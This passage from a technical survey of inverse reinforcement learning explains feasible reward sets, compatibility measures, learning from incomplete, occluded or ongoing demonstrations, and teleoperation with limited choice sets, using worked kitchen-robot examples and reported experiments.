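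An algorithm could achieve that by always returning the empty set as the inner set and the set of all rewards as the outer set. Lazzati and colleagues therefore also proved that PIRLO's estimates approach the ideal inner and outer sets as the data grow. The guarantee requires extra data, with a term that grows with the sixth power of H. Checking a reward against all the models exactly is hard, so PIRLO allows different transition models for the expert's action and the alternative in the same comparison. This makes the inner set smaller and the outer set larger, but the guarantee still holds and the check is fast.

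The paper proposes using PIRLO to sanity-check rewards that were written by hand or produced by any other IRL method. PIRLO classifies each reward as almost certainly feasible, almost certainly infeasible or undecided. The paper tests this on highway-driving data with rewards that a person could interpret.

The number of expert recordings needed depends mainly on the rarest situation the expert encounters. This expert always does the same thing in the same state, so seeing each situation once is enough. But if a situation comes up in one run out of a hundred, it takes about 300 recordings to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

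### When the only data come from the expert

In many applications the only data are recordings of an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. Lazzati and colleagues call their result for this case a "bitter lesson". In every state the expert visits, every reward in the inner set gives the expert's action an immediate reward at least as high as that of any other action. The recordings don't show where the other actions lead, so one of the transition models that fit them sends those actions to the same place as the expert's. Under that model the actions differ only in their immediate reward, so the expert's must be at least as high.

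This excludes many of the rewards people have, because people often put up with something they mildly dislike now to avoid something worse later. Suppose the detour begins with a stiff gate, and the person's reward is −0.05 for the gate, −1 for the rug and 0 for everything else. They open the gate every time. Their true reward is not in the inner set, because the demonstrations don't rule out that walking straight on would have avoided both the gate and the rug.

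The inner set always contains a reward that gives 0 for copying the expert and −1 for doing anything else. A robot that maximises this reward imitates the expert, and Lazzati and colleagues note that IRL restricted in this way has the same limitations as behaviour cloning.

The bitter lesson applies to what the learner can be sure of. The person's true reward is still in the outer set, and a learner with a prior over transition models could give it a high probability. The problem also eases if the learner knows the effects of some other action and they differ from the effects of the expert's action. The inner set then contains at least one reward that makes the other action more attractive in the short term. For example, a laboratory with a good simulator of the kitchen would know that walking straight on leads to the rug.

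### Degrees of compatibility

Under both definitions a reward is either feasible or not. The 2025 paper replaces this with a measure. In its example, a person offered a muffin, a cake and a soup takes the muffin. One reward gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. Another gives 0 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. The feasible set excludes both because neither makes the muffin the best choice, although the first is nearly right and the second is badly wrong. The paper defines the *(non)compatibility* of a reward r as:

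C(r) = the highest return any policy can reach under r − the expert's return under r

C(r) is 0.01 for the nearly right reward, 1 for the other, and 0 for every reward in the feasible set. The learner accepts any reward with C(r) at most a threshold Δ. Swapping the values of the cake and the soup in the nearly right reward leaves its score at 0.01. That is reasonable, because taking the muffin gives no evidence about whether someone prefers the cake or the soup.

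The measure also helps when there are too many states to visit. Suppose a building has a million rooms, and a person starts in a random room and chooses once between two buttons, left and right. The reward is a single unknown number, θ, for pressing left in any room. If the person presses left in every room, any θ of 0 or more fits. If they press right in one room and left in the rest, only θ = 0 fits. A learner that has seen the person press left in all the rooms but one still does not know which set is correct. Lazzati and colleagues used examples like this to prove that learning the feasible set can require observing the expert at least once in every state, even when the reward and the transitions have a simple linear structure.

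The exception hardly affects C(r). With θ = 1, a person who presses right in one room out of a million loses a millionth of a point on average. A learner that accepts a small error can therefore ignore most rooms. If the learner can also explore the environment itself, and the rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, the number of samples it needs grows with d rather than the number of states.

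An offline learner has the same trouble with the closed door, since the pantry reward has a C of 0 in one house and 1 in the other. It can compute the lowest and highest C over all the transition models that fit the recordings. The 2025 algorithm does this by averaging the expert's return over the recordings, then planning backwards from the last step twice. Both passes use the observed frequencies for actions in the data. For missing actions, one pass assumes they lead to the best possible next state and the other assumes they lead to the worst. The optimistic pass gives the highest C because it assumes the expert passed up the most reward. For the pantry reward the two results are 0 and 1, and the learner reports whether each is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0, the two answers show whether the reward is in the outer and inner sets.

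A threshold above 0 makes the bitter lesson less severe. For the person with the stiff gate, the true reward has a lowest C of 0 and a highest C of 0.05, so a learner with a threshold of 0.1 accepts it even in the worst case. A higher threshold accepts more rewards of this kind, but also more wrong ones. The offline method also no longer needs the explorer to have taken the expert's actions. But it works only when there are few enough states to list, because it needs a record of which state-action pairs the data visited. Lazzati and colleagues left large offline problems for later work.

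### Treating what nobody did as worse

A robot that has to act now may need an assumption about unvisited places. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, propose one in the form of a penalty. Their data come from several imperfect demonstrators, each with a known bound ε on how far their return falls short of the best. For every state-action pair that none of them visited, they require:

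v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] + δ

Here v(s) is an upper estimate of the return available from state s, and δ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. With δ = 0, the inequality would hold for every action, because an action can't be worth more than the best available. With a positive δ, the learner keeps a reward only if the value of each unvisited action is at least δ below v(s).

Kim and colleagues proved that, under any reward that meets this condition, a policy falls short of the best return by at least δ × (the share of its discounted time in unvisited pairs) − (the smallest ε). If δ is 0.1 and the best demonstrator is within 0.02 of optimal, a policy that spends half its discounted time in unvisited pairs is at least 0.03 short. With these values, the bound is negative, and so uninformative, when the share is below 20%. The penalty also discourages degenerate rewards, such as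 a reward that is the same everywhere.

The penalty in effect assumes that if nobody did something, it was worse than what they did. That makes sense for the rug, which the demonstrators could have crossed every day, but less sense for options they didn't have or didn't know about. If a builder later opens a doorway that halves the distance to the sink, the robot will be reluctant to use it. The penalty is also little help with the vase. If nobody demonstrated anything in the hall, the penalty gives the robot a reason to stay out. But once the robot is there, every action is equally unvisited, so the penalty gives it no reason to go round the vase.

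More coverage reduces the ambiguity without this assumption. Kim and colleagues scale rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. Suppose the demonstrations so far have visited 50 pairs. A reward spread equally over those pairs makes all the existing demonstrators optimal. A new demonstrator who spends a fifth of their time on other pairs falls short of optimal by 0.2/50, or 0.004, under that reward. If the demonstrator is known to be within ε of optimal and ε is smaller than 0.004, the learner can rule the reward out. The theorem therefore needs a fairly small ε, and ε must shrink as the number of visited pairs grows.

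Kim and colleagues tested the effect of coverage on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew only one shortcut and otherwise took the ordinary route, so adding demonstrators increased coverage without improving anyone's skill. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, and this shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. A maximum-entropy method fitted to the same data barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. The version of their method in this test did not include δ, so the result is evidence for collecting wider data but not for the penalty.

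### Coverage across tasks

Nobody can demonstrate every task in advance, but a person can demonstrate only when the robot gets something wrong. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) analyses a robot that does a sequence of tasks for the same person. The reward in each task is θ + R. The robot knows R, which is specific to the task, but has to learn θ, which represents the preferences the person brings to every task. In one of the paper's examples, R rewards a self-driving car for completing a parallel park, and θ covers preferences such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

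Seeing many tasks removes nearly all the ambiguity about θ. Amin and colleagues proved that θ and an alternative θ′ lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant, so even potential shaping is no longer a problem. The proof uses a task with R = −θ′. All policies are then equally good under θ′, but they are equally good under θ only if θ − θ′ is the same in every state.

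If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. Amin and colleagues let the person start in any state and either stay there or move to a neutral spot with a reward of 0. For example, if the person starts beside the vase and leaves when the task adds no reward for staying, θ there is at most 0. If they still leave when the task adds 0.5, θ is at most −0.5, and the next task adds 0.75. One task can add a different reward to each state, so the number of tasks does not depend on the number of states. With rewards between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find all of them to within 0.01. But one demonstration here means the person's behaviour from every starting state, which is 999 choices when there are 1,000 states. The learner must also be able to set up any task, while Villin and colleagues' learner picks from the environments available.

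More realistically, the tasks arrive in any order, possibly the worst one. The robot proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best by more than ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates; otherwise they do nothing. The robot keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) in the space of possible θ that is sure to contain the true θ, and it plans as if θ were at the centre. Each demonstration shows that the person's policy beats the robot's under the true θ, although it does not under the centre. The true θ must therefore lie on one side of a cut through the centre, so the robot discards the other half and fits the smallest ellipsoid around what is left.

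With d unknown preferences, each surprise multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). The cuts never remove a small region around the true θ, so there can be at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) surprises. With ε at 0.1, that is 48 surprises for two preferences and about 1,065 for ten. Amin and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, the number of surprises for any algorithm grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε). Someone who sets the tasks can test one preference at a time, always where the robot has an even chance of being wrong.

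| Who chooses the tasks | What the person demonstrates | How many times |
|---|---|---|
| The learner | Behaviour from every starting state | Order of log(1/ε) |
| Anyone | The optimal policy for the task | At most order of d² log(d/ε) |
| Anyone | One trajectory, from the state where the robot erred | At most order of (d²/ε²) log(d/(δε)), with probability 1 − δ |

In the last row, δ is the allowed chance of failure. The person starts where the robot went wrong because a new demonstration from the beginning might never pass through that point. A single trajectory is a noisy sample, so the learner updates its estimate only after a batch of mistakes.

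These limits hold only if the robot knows the transition model and the task reward, and the person behaves optimally and notices when the robot doesn't. Amin and colleagues say that a shortfall the person doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. That is reasonable for matters of taste but less so for a scratch on the floor that someone finds a month later.

They also assume that θ is the same in every task. The forum post *Data for IRL* argues that learners need data from many different contexts because human values depend on context. In its example, observing someone discuss nuclear disarmament would be a poor way to infer how they weigh freedom against safety in a pandemic. A commenter doubted that this was a crucial obstacle and thought that people's poor planning and limited knowledge were much harder problems.

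In Repeated IRL, if the state includes the context, θ can still be fixed, but there are more preferences to learn. Increasing the number of preferences from 10 to 20 raises the limit on surprises from about 1,065 to about 4,360. The commenter is right that this is not a barrier in principle, but it is a lot of demonstrations to ask of one person.

The theorem limits the number of surprises, but not when they happen or how much harm they do. A robot might carry mugs for a year without a complaint before anyone sends it down the hall. If the person reviews the proposed policy before the robot acts, they can stop it. In the single-trajectory version, the robot acts before the person responds, so the vase may already be broken when the demonstration starts.

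## Demonstrations with gaps and demonstrations still under way

The demonstrations so far were complete recordings, from the door to the sink. In practice another worker walks in front of the camera, or a taxi loses its GPS signal halfway through a trip. These missing steps are a different problem from the vase in the hall, because the person did take them, and for the same reasons as the rest. The learner just doesn't know which steps they were. It can still consider every way of filling the gap and add up the probabilities:

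P(w | visible part) ∝ P(w) × Σ P(visible part, hidden part | w), summing over every hidden part that fits

In the earlier kitchen example with two routes, w is 0, 1 or 5 with equal prior probability and β = 1. Suppose a camera films the person only at the door and then at the sink, and nobody records how long the walk took. Both routes fit the film, and their probabilities add up to 1 for every w, so the posterior stays at one third for each value, however many walks are filmed this way. If a clock also records that the walk took five steps, only the detour fits, and the posterior becomes 0.09, 0.20 and 0.71 for w = 0, 1 and 5, the same as if the learner had watched the whole walk.

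A gap can be evidence. Suppose the camera covers the detour but not the rug, and the person takes the detour on 73 walks out of 100. On the other 27, they leave the door, go out of view and reappear at the sink. A learner that models what the camera covers can rule out the detour on those 27 walks, because the camera would have recorded it. It then infers w = 3, as it would from a complete record.

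### Four ways to handle the gap

The simplest treatment is to drop whatever is incomplete. In the last example that leaves 73 detours and no crossings, so the fitted w grows without limit. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018) describes an early method by Kenneth Bogert and Prashant Doshi that avoids this bias by counting features only in visible states, both in the recordings and in the learner's predictions. In this kitchen it would compare the 73 filmed detours with the number its weights predict, and also arrive at w = 3. But it cannot use the clock, so it has nothing to compare if the film shows only the door and the sink.

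*Expectation-maximisation* (EM) fills the gaps with estimates and then refines them. The E-step uses the current weights to compute the probability of each way of filling a gap, and averages the features using those probabilities. The M-step fits new weights to those averages as if they were real observations, and the two steps repeat until the weights stop changing. Suppose the camera films 50 walks out of 100, and 40 of those are detours. Starting from w = 1, the learner estimates that 27% of the unseen walks were detours. That makes about 53 detours in all, and refitting gives w = 2.14. The next round gives 67 detours and w = 2.69. The process settles at 80 detours and w = 3.39, the value that the filmed walks alone would have given. If the camera never worked, the learner would fill in 27% every time and return the starting weight.

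According to *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2022), the first maximum-entropy method for partial observations, from 2012, never used the learned model to revise its estimate of where the person had been, which could lead to wrong results. EM, however, can settle on weights that are only locally the best, so Arora and colleagues restart it from several random points and keep the solution with the highest entropy.

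*A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2021) extends EM to recordings in which the camera also picks up other people and objects, by estimating which source produced each observation. The model can use a reflection in a robot's chrome plating to fill a gap in the direct view.

### Summing directly, and the onion test

EM handles the sum over the hidden parts of a demonstration indirectly. Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, compute the sum directly and use its gradient to find the most probable reward weights. Their largest test problem has 144 states and 5 actions, so about 270 billion sequences could in principle fill a gap of four steps. Their method searches from both ends of the gap and keeps only the sequences that connect them.

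They also allow for camera errors by multiplying in the probability of each observation given what the person did. Suppose the camera reports the detour and is right 70% of the time. The likelihood is then 0.7 × P(detour) + 0.3 × P(direct route), and the posterior in the kitchen is 0.24, 0.28 and 0.47. A learner that assumed the camera was always right would give w = 5 a probability of 0.71.

The main test was onion sorting, a job from a vegetable-processing line. A person picked up onions, inspected them and put the blemished ones in a bin, while a depth camera recorded 12 demonstrations. People walking past hid an average of four states in each demonstration, and Suresh and Doshi estimated that about 30% of the readings were wrong. A Sawyer robot arm then sorted 50 fake onions using the policy each method had learned.

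| | Summing out the hidden steps | EM |
|---|---|---|
| Blemished onions in the bin | 23 | 16 |
| Good onions in the bin | 2 | 10 |
| Blemished onions missed | 7 | 9 |
| Precision (share of binned onions that were blemished) | 0.92 | 0.615 |
| Recall (share of blemished onions that were binned) | 0.767 | 0.64 |

The difference in precision is large, but the difference in recall is less convincing because it comes from 7 misses in 30 blemished onions against 9 in 25. Summing was more than ten times faster than EM on this task, though slightly slower on a toy problem with 16 squares. The two methods also use different models of the person, and only one has a prior, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of how they treat gaps.

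### Long gaps and linear equations

The number of ways to fill a gap grows quickly with its length. Mai, Low and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, avoid listing them. The current weights determine the probability of moving from each state to each neighbour. The chance of reaching a state is the sum, over its neighbours, of the chance of reaching the neighbour times the chance of moving from there to the state. Applying this to every state gives a system of linear equations, whose solution gives the probability of getting from one end of a gap to the other by any path.

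One system covers all the gaps in trips to the same destination, so the number of systems doesn't depend on the number of gaps. With T features and N destinations, the learner solves (T + 1)(1 + N) systems for each set of weights it tries, including those for the gradient. With 4 features and 100 destinations, that is 505 systems.

Because the equations combine paths of every length, they ignore how long the gap lasted. In the kitchen, the probability of getting from the door to the sink is 1 for every w, so the posterior stays at the prior even if the gap is known to have lasted five steps. This matters little for taxis, where traffic makes time a poor guide to the number of roads driven. To use the length of the gap in the kitchen, a learner can apply the one-step probabilities five times.

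Suresh and Doshi object that the method requires a network without cycles, which is rare in practice. Mai and colleagues' theorem also guarantees a solution for networks with cycles, if the rewards for leaving a state are negative enough that their exponentials add up to less than 1. At a junction with three exits and equal rewards, each reward must be below about −1.1. Cycles cause another problem, because the equations then give the expected number of visits to a state, which exceeds the probability of reaching it if people pass the same place twice. This error should be small when the rewards for circling back are strongly negative.

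The test data were 1,832 taxi trips on a network of 7,288 road links. With complete trips, the linear equations took 1.5 seconds and the usual recursion took 96.1, and both gave nearly the same weights. Mai and colleagues then removed one continuous stretch from each trip and checked how well the learned weights explained the complete trips. When each link had less than a 40% chance of being removed, all the methods did about equally well. As the chance rose to 90%, the linear equations did clearly better, and EM did worse than simply dropping the gaps. To limit running time, the two versions of EM tested considered only paths up to length 5 or 8, which is too short for long gaps, so the result is evidence against such approximations more than against EM itself.

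### When the record omits what the person saw

A recording can include every step and still omit something that influenced the person. Suppose they walk round the rug when their mug is full and across it when the mug is empty, but the record doesn't show how full the mug was. If it was full on 73 days out of 100, the learner infers w = 3 and treats the other 27 walks as mistakes, although the person made none. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of all patients, and treatment B for everyone else. If nobody recorded blood pressure, IRL may infer that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

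Benac and colleagues estimate how much information would have to be missing if the experts had chosen well, but they do not try to recover it. Their method first fits one reward to all the episodes and freezes it. It then gives each episode its own adjustment to that reward and penalises large adjustments, so that they are only as big as they need to be to explain the recorded actions. The average size of the adjustments measures how much information might be missing.

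In simulated navigation tasks, the size was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined one turn, 1.1 when one fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts determined two turns. In a cancer-treatment simulator, it rose from 0.54 to 0.91 to 1.65 as Benac and colleagues hid more variables. They also used real intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure, where the size was 13.66 with only the time visible, 13.56 after adding variables that hardly predict treatment, and 5.63 with all the recorded variables. So the measure depends more on how relevant the missing variables are than on how many are missing.

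The remaining 5.63 could come from bedside impressions that nobody wrote down, or from doctors who disagree or make mistakes. The method cannot distinguish these causes because it assumes the doctors chose well.

### Trajectories that arrive one at a time

Robots often receive demonstrations over weeks instead of all at once. In principle, a Bayesian learner reaches the same posterior either way, because it can use the posterior from earlier demonstrations as the prior for later ones. In practice, refitting to the whole record takes longer each time the record grows.

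Arora and colleagues divide learning into sessions. In each session, the learner processes only the new trajectories, fills their gaps by EM and combines the result with a running average of the features from earlier sessions. It starts from the previous session's weights, which usually need little adjustment. The running average also retains the early guesses about hidden steps, which the learner made with worse weights, though these guesses count for less as more trajectories are added.

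Arora and colleagues proved that the learned weights eventually explain the data almost as well as the true ones, but this takes a very large number of demonstrations. For complete trajectories, the chance of missing the target by more than ε is at most 2K exp(−nε²(1 − γ)²/(2K²)), with K features and n trajectories. With 6 features, a discount of 0.9 and an ε of 0.5, reducing that chance to 10% takes about 138,000 trajectories.

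In a simulation, a robot watched from a fixed spot as two guards patrolled a hallway, inferred their preferences and tried to reach a goal unseen. The session method learned about as accurately as the batch method, which refits everything, in as little as a quarter of the time. With the whole patrol in view, the robot reached the goal in about 65% of runs using the session method, while the batch method never exceeded 40%, largely because it often ran out of time. Arora (2023), in *Framework and Algorithms for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Imperfect Observations*, later tested the session method on physical robots that could see less than 30% of the patrol.

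*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) treats a simpler setting, in which the learner answers a question and then sees someone else's answer. The learner keeps a weight on each candidate reward function. It lowers the weight if the demonstrated answer was poor under that function and raises it if its own answer was poor. The guarantee on total reward does not require the demonstrator to be optimal.

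### Inferring a reward before the trajectory ends

All of these methods start learning only after a trajectory has finished. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) addresses cases where that is too late, such as working out where a gunman in a building is heading in order to evacuate people. Its learner updates the reward after every step it observes.

An obvious way to learn from a demonstration still under way is to run ordinary IRL on the steps so far, comparing the person's first t steps with the first t steps of the learner's own policy. Liu and Zhu call this myopic because it treats the current step as the last one. Suppose the rug in the kitchen begins at the second step, and the person has just taken the first step of the detour. Both routes are one step long so far and neither has touched the rug, so the learner has no reason to change w. But the person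 has already made the only choice that matters, and the detour's two extra steps, which are the evidence about the rug, are still to come.

Liu and Zhu's method, MERIT-IRL, fills in the future. It runs the current policy forward from the person's latest step until the trajectory is complete, then compares the result with a complete trajectory that the same policy produces from the start. For each observed step, the loss is:

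L_t(θ) = −γ^t log π_θ(a_t | s_t) + (λγ^t/2) ‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is small when the policy π_θ, which is the soft-optimal policy for reward weights θ, makes the observed action likely. The second keeps θ close to a starting point θ̄. If the reward is linear in known features, the gradient of the total loss so far is:

(expected features of the learner's own trajectory) − (features of the observed steps + expected features of the learner's completion) + λ(1 − γ^(t+1))/(1 − γ) × (θ − θ̄)

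Each update moves θ a small distance against this gradient. Ignoring the last term and the discount, suppose the learner's current estimate is w = 1. Its policy crosses the rug 73% of the time, while no completion of the observed step crosses it. This difference of 0.73 pushes the rug weight down, and with a step size of 0.5, w rises to about 1.37 after one observation. As the person continues, real steps replace the imagined ones, and the method becomes ordinary IRL. Early on, the completion can only reflect the learner's current estimate. If the person is heading for a window beyond the sink, but the learner's estimate doesn't include the window as a possible goal, the learner will complete the walk at the sink.

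The starting point θ̄ provides some of the missing knowledge. Liu and Zhu obtain it from related tasks in the same environment, where other experts have different rewards. For each task, they fit weights to a single trajectory and check how well those weights predict many other trajectories from the same task. They choose the θ̄ that gives the best predictions on average. A learner that had watched 50 other households would start with a typical rug penalty and adjust it for this person. The approach assumes that this person's reward comes from the same distribution as the other experts' rewards.

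Liu and Zhu also prove regret bounds. Regret here is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weights in hindsight, so it measures how well the learner predicts the expert's steps, not how much return a robot loses. If the reward is linear, the regret after T steps grows at most in proportion to log T. Since log T grows much more slowly than T, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. For nonlinear rewards such as neural networks, Liu and Zhu bound a weaker quantity, *local regret*, by a term of order √T log T. If local regret is small, minor changes to the weights would not help, but much better weights may still exist.

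The logarithmic bound is weaker than it sounds because the loss is discounted, so poor predictions late in the trajectory would hardly affect the regret.

The experiments give more information about late steps. In one set, simulated robots tried to keep to a target speed for 1,000 steps, and the learner saw a single trajectory. On the robot called HalfCheetah, MERIT-IRL performed about as well as the expert after 400 steps, while a version without the learned starting point needed more than 900. The final returns show what each part contributed:

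| Method (HalfCheetah) | Final return |
|---|---|
| Expert | −182 |
| Ordinary IRL on the complete trajectory, with the learned starting point | −209 |
| MERIT-IRL | −215 |
| Without the learned starting point | −387 |
| Comparing prefixes, with the learned starting point | −548 |
| Comparing prefixes, without it | −765 |

The completion step made more difference than the starting point. The test was also an easy one for the starting point, because the test tasks' target speeds (1.5 to 2) fell within the range of the related tasks (0 to 3). The starting point would help a person with unusual preferences less.

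In a stock-trading simulation with real 2021 prices, MERIT-IRL matched a simulated investor after 140 of 252 trading days. In the simulated building, the gunman's path was 140 steps long. The reward learned from the first 40 steps did not yet show the target, but the policy learned from the first 80 (57%) reached it every time. The experts in all three tests were programs or simulated agents, so the tests do not show how the method copes with a person who changes their mind halfway.

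### Later methods

*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) updates a neural-network reward after each new expert sample, without storing the earlier ones. The method draws one sample from the learner's policy, then raises the reward for what the expert did and lowers it for what the learner did. A matrix that accumulates information about the curvature of the loss sets the size of each update, as in a Kalman filter, the standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements.

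Given one expert trajectory per task, the method had the highest average return during training on all four simulated control tasks in the main comparison. Its advantage was large on a car hill-climbing task (0.68 of the expert's return, against 0.25 for the next best method) and negligible on a hopping robot (0.803 against 0.799). Averaging over training favours methods that learn quickly, so these figures are weaker evidence about the final reward. The comparison did not include MERIT-IRL. The method also does not complete the unfinished trajectory, so Liu and Zhu's objection to comparing prefixes may apply to it.

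*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as Liu and Zhu, lets the learner act while it infers the expert's reward. In one example, a car and a pedestrian cross the same junction with different destinations. The algorithm alternates between estimating the expert's reward from their interactions and improving the learner's own behaviour, and its error bound halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. The learner has to allow for its own effect on the behaviour it observes, because a pedestrian who waits at the kerb may be in no hurry or may doubt that the car will stop.

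## Teleoperated data and the expert assumption

Most of the experts in the experiments so far were programs that controlled the same simulated body as the learner. A person teaching a robot arm to carry a mug has a different body, and the way they carry a mug doesn't show which joints the arm should turn. IRL works from states and actions, so someone or something has to translate the person's movements into the arm's states and actions.

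### Driving the robot's own body

In teleoperation, a person works out how the robot should move and drives its arm with a joystick, a headset or a small copy of the arm. The robot logs its own joint angles and motor commands, so every recorded step is a state it can be in and an action it can take. The learner can also use the robot's own transition model, without modeling how a human arm moves. The drawback is that the person has to work through the interface. A two-axis joystick controls two movements at a time, while an arm may have seven joints, and the operator often can't feel when the mug touches the table.

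In hand-guiding, the person takes hold of the robot's arm and moves it through the task. The record is again in the robot's own joint angles, and the person can feel the contact. But the record doesn't include the motor commands that would move the arm along the same path. The person's hands also appear in the camera images but will be missing when the robot works alone. Guiding two arms at once is awkward for one person.

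People are most skilful with their own hands, and filming them is cheap, but the learner then needs a model that turns video frames into actions. Any such model contains assumptions about people. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a video of two pilots flying a plane. The frames show only part of the scene and jump forward in time, and an important action might be a nudge of the controls or a nod. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, the learner has to either count the blow as evidence of what the pilot values or ignore it. An off-the-shelf program for recognising actions has an answer to this built in. The learner can't correct that answer from the video, because the frames don't show what went on in the pilot's mind.

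Video still suits IRL better than behaviour cloning in one respect, because a cloned policy needs actions that the robot can carry out, while a penalty for spilled coffee applies to people and robots alike. The learner can infer the penalty from a person's movements and then plan the robot's own. With video, the sum in the Boltzmann formula has to run over everything the person could have done, including stepping over a rug that a wheeled robot has to cross. In teleoperation, the sum should run over the routes the operator could have driven, which may be far fewer than the routes the robot could follow.

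### What the operator could have done

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe a person who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. An expert could keep the cup roughly level, but this person can't coordinate the joints well enough, and the best they can do is avoid turning the cup over. The demonstration spills 75% of the coffee. The robot has to decide whether the person meant to tilt the cup or couldn't help it.

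The answer depends on the *choice set*, the trajectories the person could have produced. Suppose the learner assumes β = 5 and starts with two equally likely rewards, one that subtracts the share of coffee spilled and one that adds it.

| Spills the learner thinks the person could have shown | Probability that they want the cup upright |
|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | 0.08 |
| 75 or 100% (the truth) | 0.78 |
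| 75% only | 0.50 |

A learner that assumes the person could have produced every trajectory treats the three cleaner ones as rejected and infers that the person likes spilling. Repeated demonstrations strengthen this error. After three such demonstrations, the learner assigns 99.9% probability to the wrong reward, while a learner with the true choice set assigns 98% to the right one. Steinhardt and Evans describe the same error more generally: if a learner wrongly believes that someone could have taken an action, it may infer that they strongly prefer not to.

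A robot will never know the choice set exactly, so Jonnavittula and Losey ask whether it should err towards assuming too many trajectories or too few. They analyse a person who always picks the best trajectory available to them, so each reward either fits the demonstration or doesn't. Adding trajectories to the assumed choice set can only rule out rewards, because an added trajectory may score higher than the demonstration. A learner that overestimates the person's options can therefore exclude the true reward and become certain of a wrong one. A learner that underestimates them never excludes the true reward, because the best trajectory in the full choice set is also the best in any subset that contains it. At worst, it learns nothing and keeps its prior.

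Jonnavittula and Losey use "risk-averse" to describe the beliefs of a learner that underestimates the operator's options, but a robot can still act recklessly on those beliefs. Suppose the joystick in the two-route kitchen can't drive the robot over the edge of the rug, although the robot can cross it on its own. The detour was then the operator's only route, so the mean rug cost w stays at its prior value of 2. A learner that wrongly counts the crossing as an option for the operator gets the earlier mean of 3.75.

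Now the robot moves to a room where the direct route still takes 3 steps and the detour takes 6. The learner that modelled the joystick wrongly has a mean of 3.75 for w, so the direct route has an expected return of −6.75 against −6 for the detour, and the robot goes round the rug. The learner that modelled the joystick correctly has a mean of 2, so the direct route has an expected return of −5, and the robot drives across. Crossing is the right choice given its prior, because the demonstrated detour was no evidence about the rug, but if the true w is 5, crossing returns 2 less than the detour. If the true w is 0, the other learner's detour returns 3 less than crossing. Which mistake is worse depends on the prior and on the stakes.

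A learner could also be unsure whether the joystick lets the operator cross the rug. If it thinks there is an even chance that the operator could have crossed, one detour raises the mean from 2 to 2.54. Ten detours leave it at 2.51, because they are as likely from an operator who can't cross as from one who chooses not to. In the second room, the robot goes round only if the mean is above 3. For one detour to raise the mean that far, the robot has to start about 75% sure that the operator could have crossed. An engineer can find out more easily by trying to drive over the rug with the joystick.

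### Comparing a demonstration with clumsier ones

Waiting for people to reveal their choice set doesn't work, because they are trying to do the task well. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a person can either tilt the mug or flip it over, and β is 5, the chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. They generate the choice set instead, by producing variations on what the person did:

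- **Noisy:** the same trajectory with small random deformations, as if the person had pressed the joystick slightly wrong.
- **Sparse:** the trajectory that stays close to the original with the fewest and smallest joystick inputs.
- **Consistent:** the trajectory that stays close to the original while changing the joystick input as little as possible.

The learner then applies the Boltzmann formula, with only the demonstrations and these variations in the denominator. Variations on the coffee demonstration spill more than the original, so the learner infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright. It can then plan a better trajectory than any it saw.

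In the user study, ten students at Virginia Tech used a two-axis joystick to drive a seven-joint arm, and gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks. In one, they dropped trash into a bin behind an obstacle. The arm had to rotate to get around the obstacle, but the joystick controlled only the gripper's position. In another, they stacked a marker while the system added noise to the arm's motion. In the third, they carried coffee with an arm that tilted the cup whenever it moved across the table. Ordinary Bayesian IRL, which assumes people can demonstrate anything, reproduced the flawed behaviour. The full method had the lowest error in the reward weights and the lowest regret, and outperformed a version that used only noisy variations. The students also rated the full method significantly higher.

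This is good evidence that the method works when its assumption holds. The experimenters had built the limits into the system, so people fell short of what they wanted in every task. The method treats each demonstration as the best the person could do, which can lead to wrong inferences. Someone who deliberately pours out half the coffee still spills less than they would in a clumsier version of the same demonstration, so the learner would infer that they wanted to keep it all. The variations also need tuning, and the settings may have to change with the environment. The participants were students, but Jonnavittula and Losey intend the method for people with disabilities, who may have limits that three kinds of variation don't describe.

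### Operators who misjudge the machine

An operator may have every option available and still choose badly because they are wrong about what the controls do. Suppose they want to put the mug down 20 cm from the edge of the table, but the arm coasts 15 cm toward the edge after they let go of the joystick. The mug ends up 5 cm from the edge each time. A learner that assumes the operator knows about the coasting will infer that they like mugs near the edge.

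Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), treat such a person as nearly optimal under the transition model the person believes in, which may differ from the real one. First, people perform tasks whose rewards the learner knows, and the learner searches for the transition model that makes their actions most likely. Each candidate model, together with a task's reward, determines a soft Q-function and therefore the probability of every action. Then the learner holds the estimated model fixed and uses it on tasks with unknown rewards, either to infer the reward or to help the person directly.

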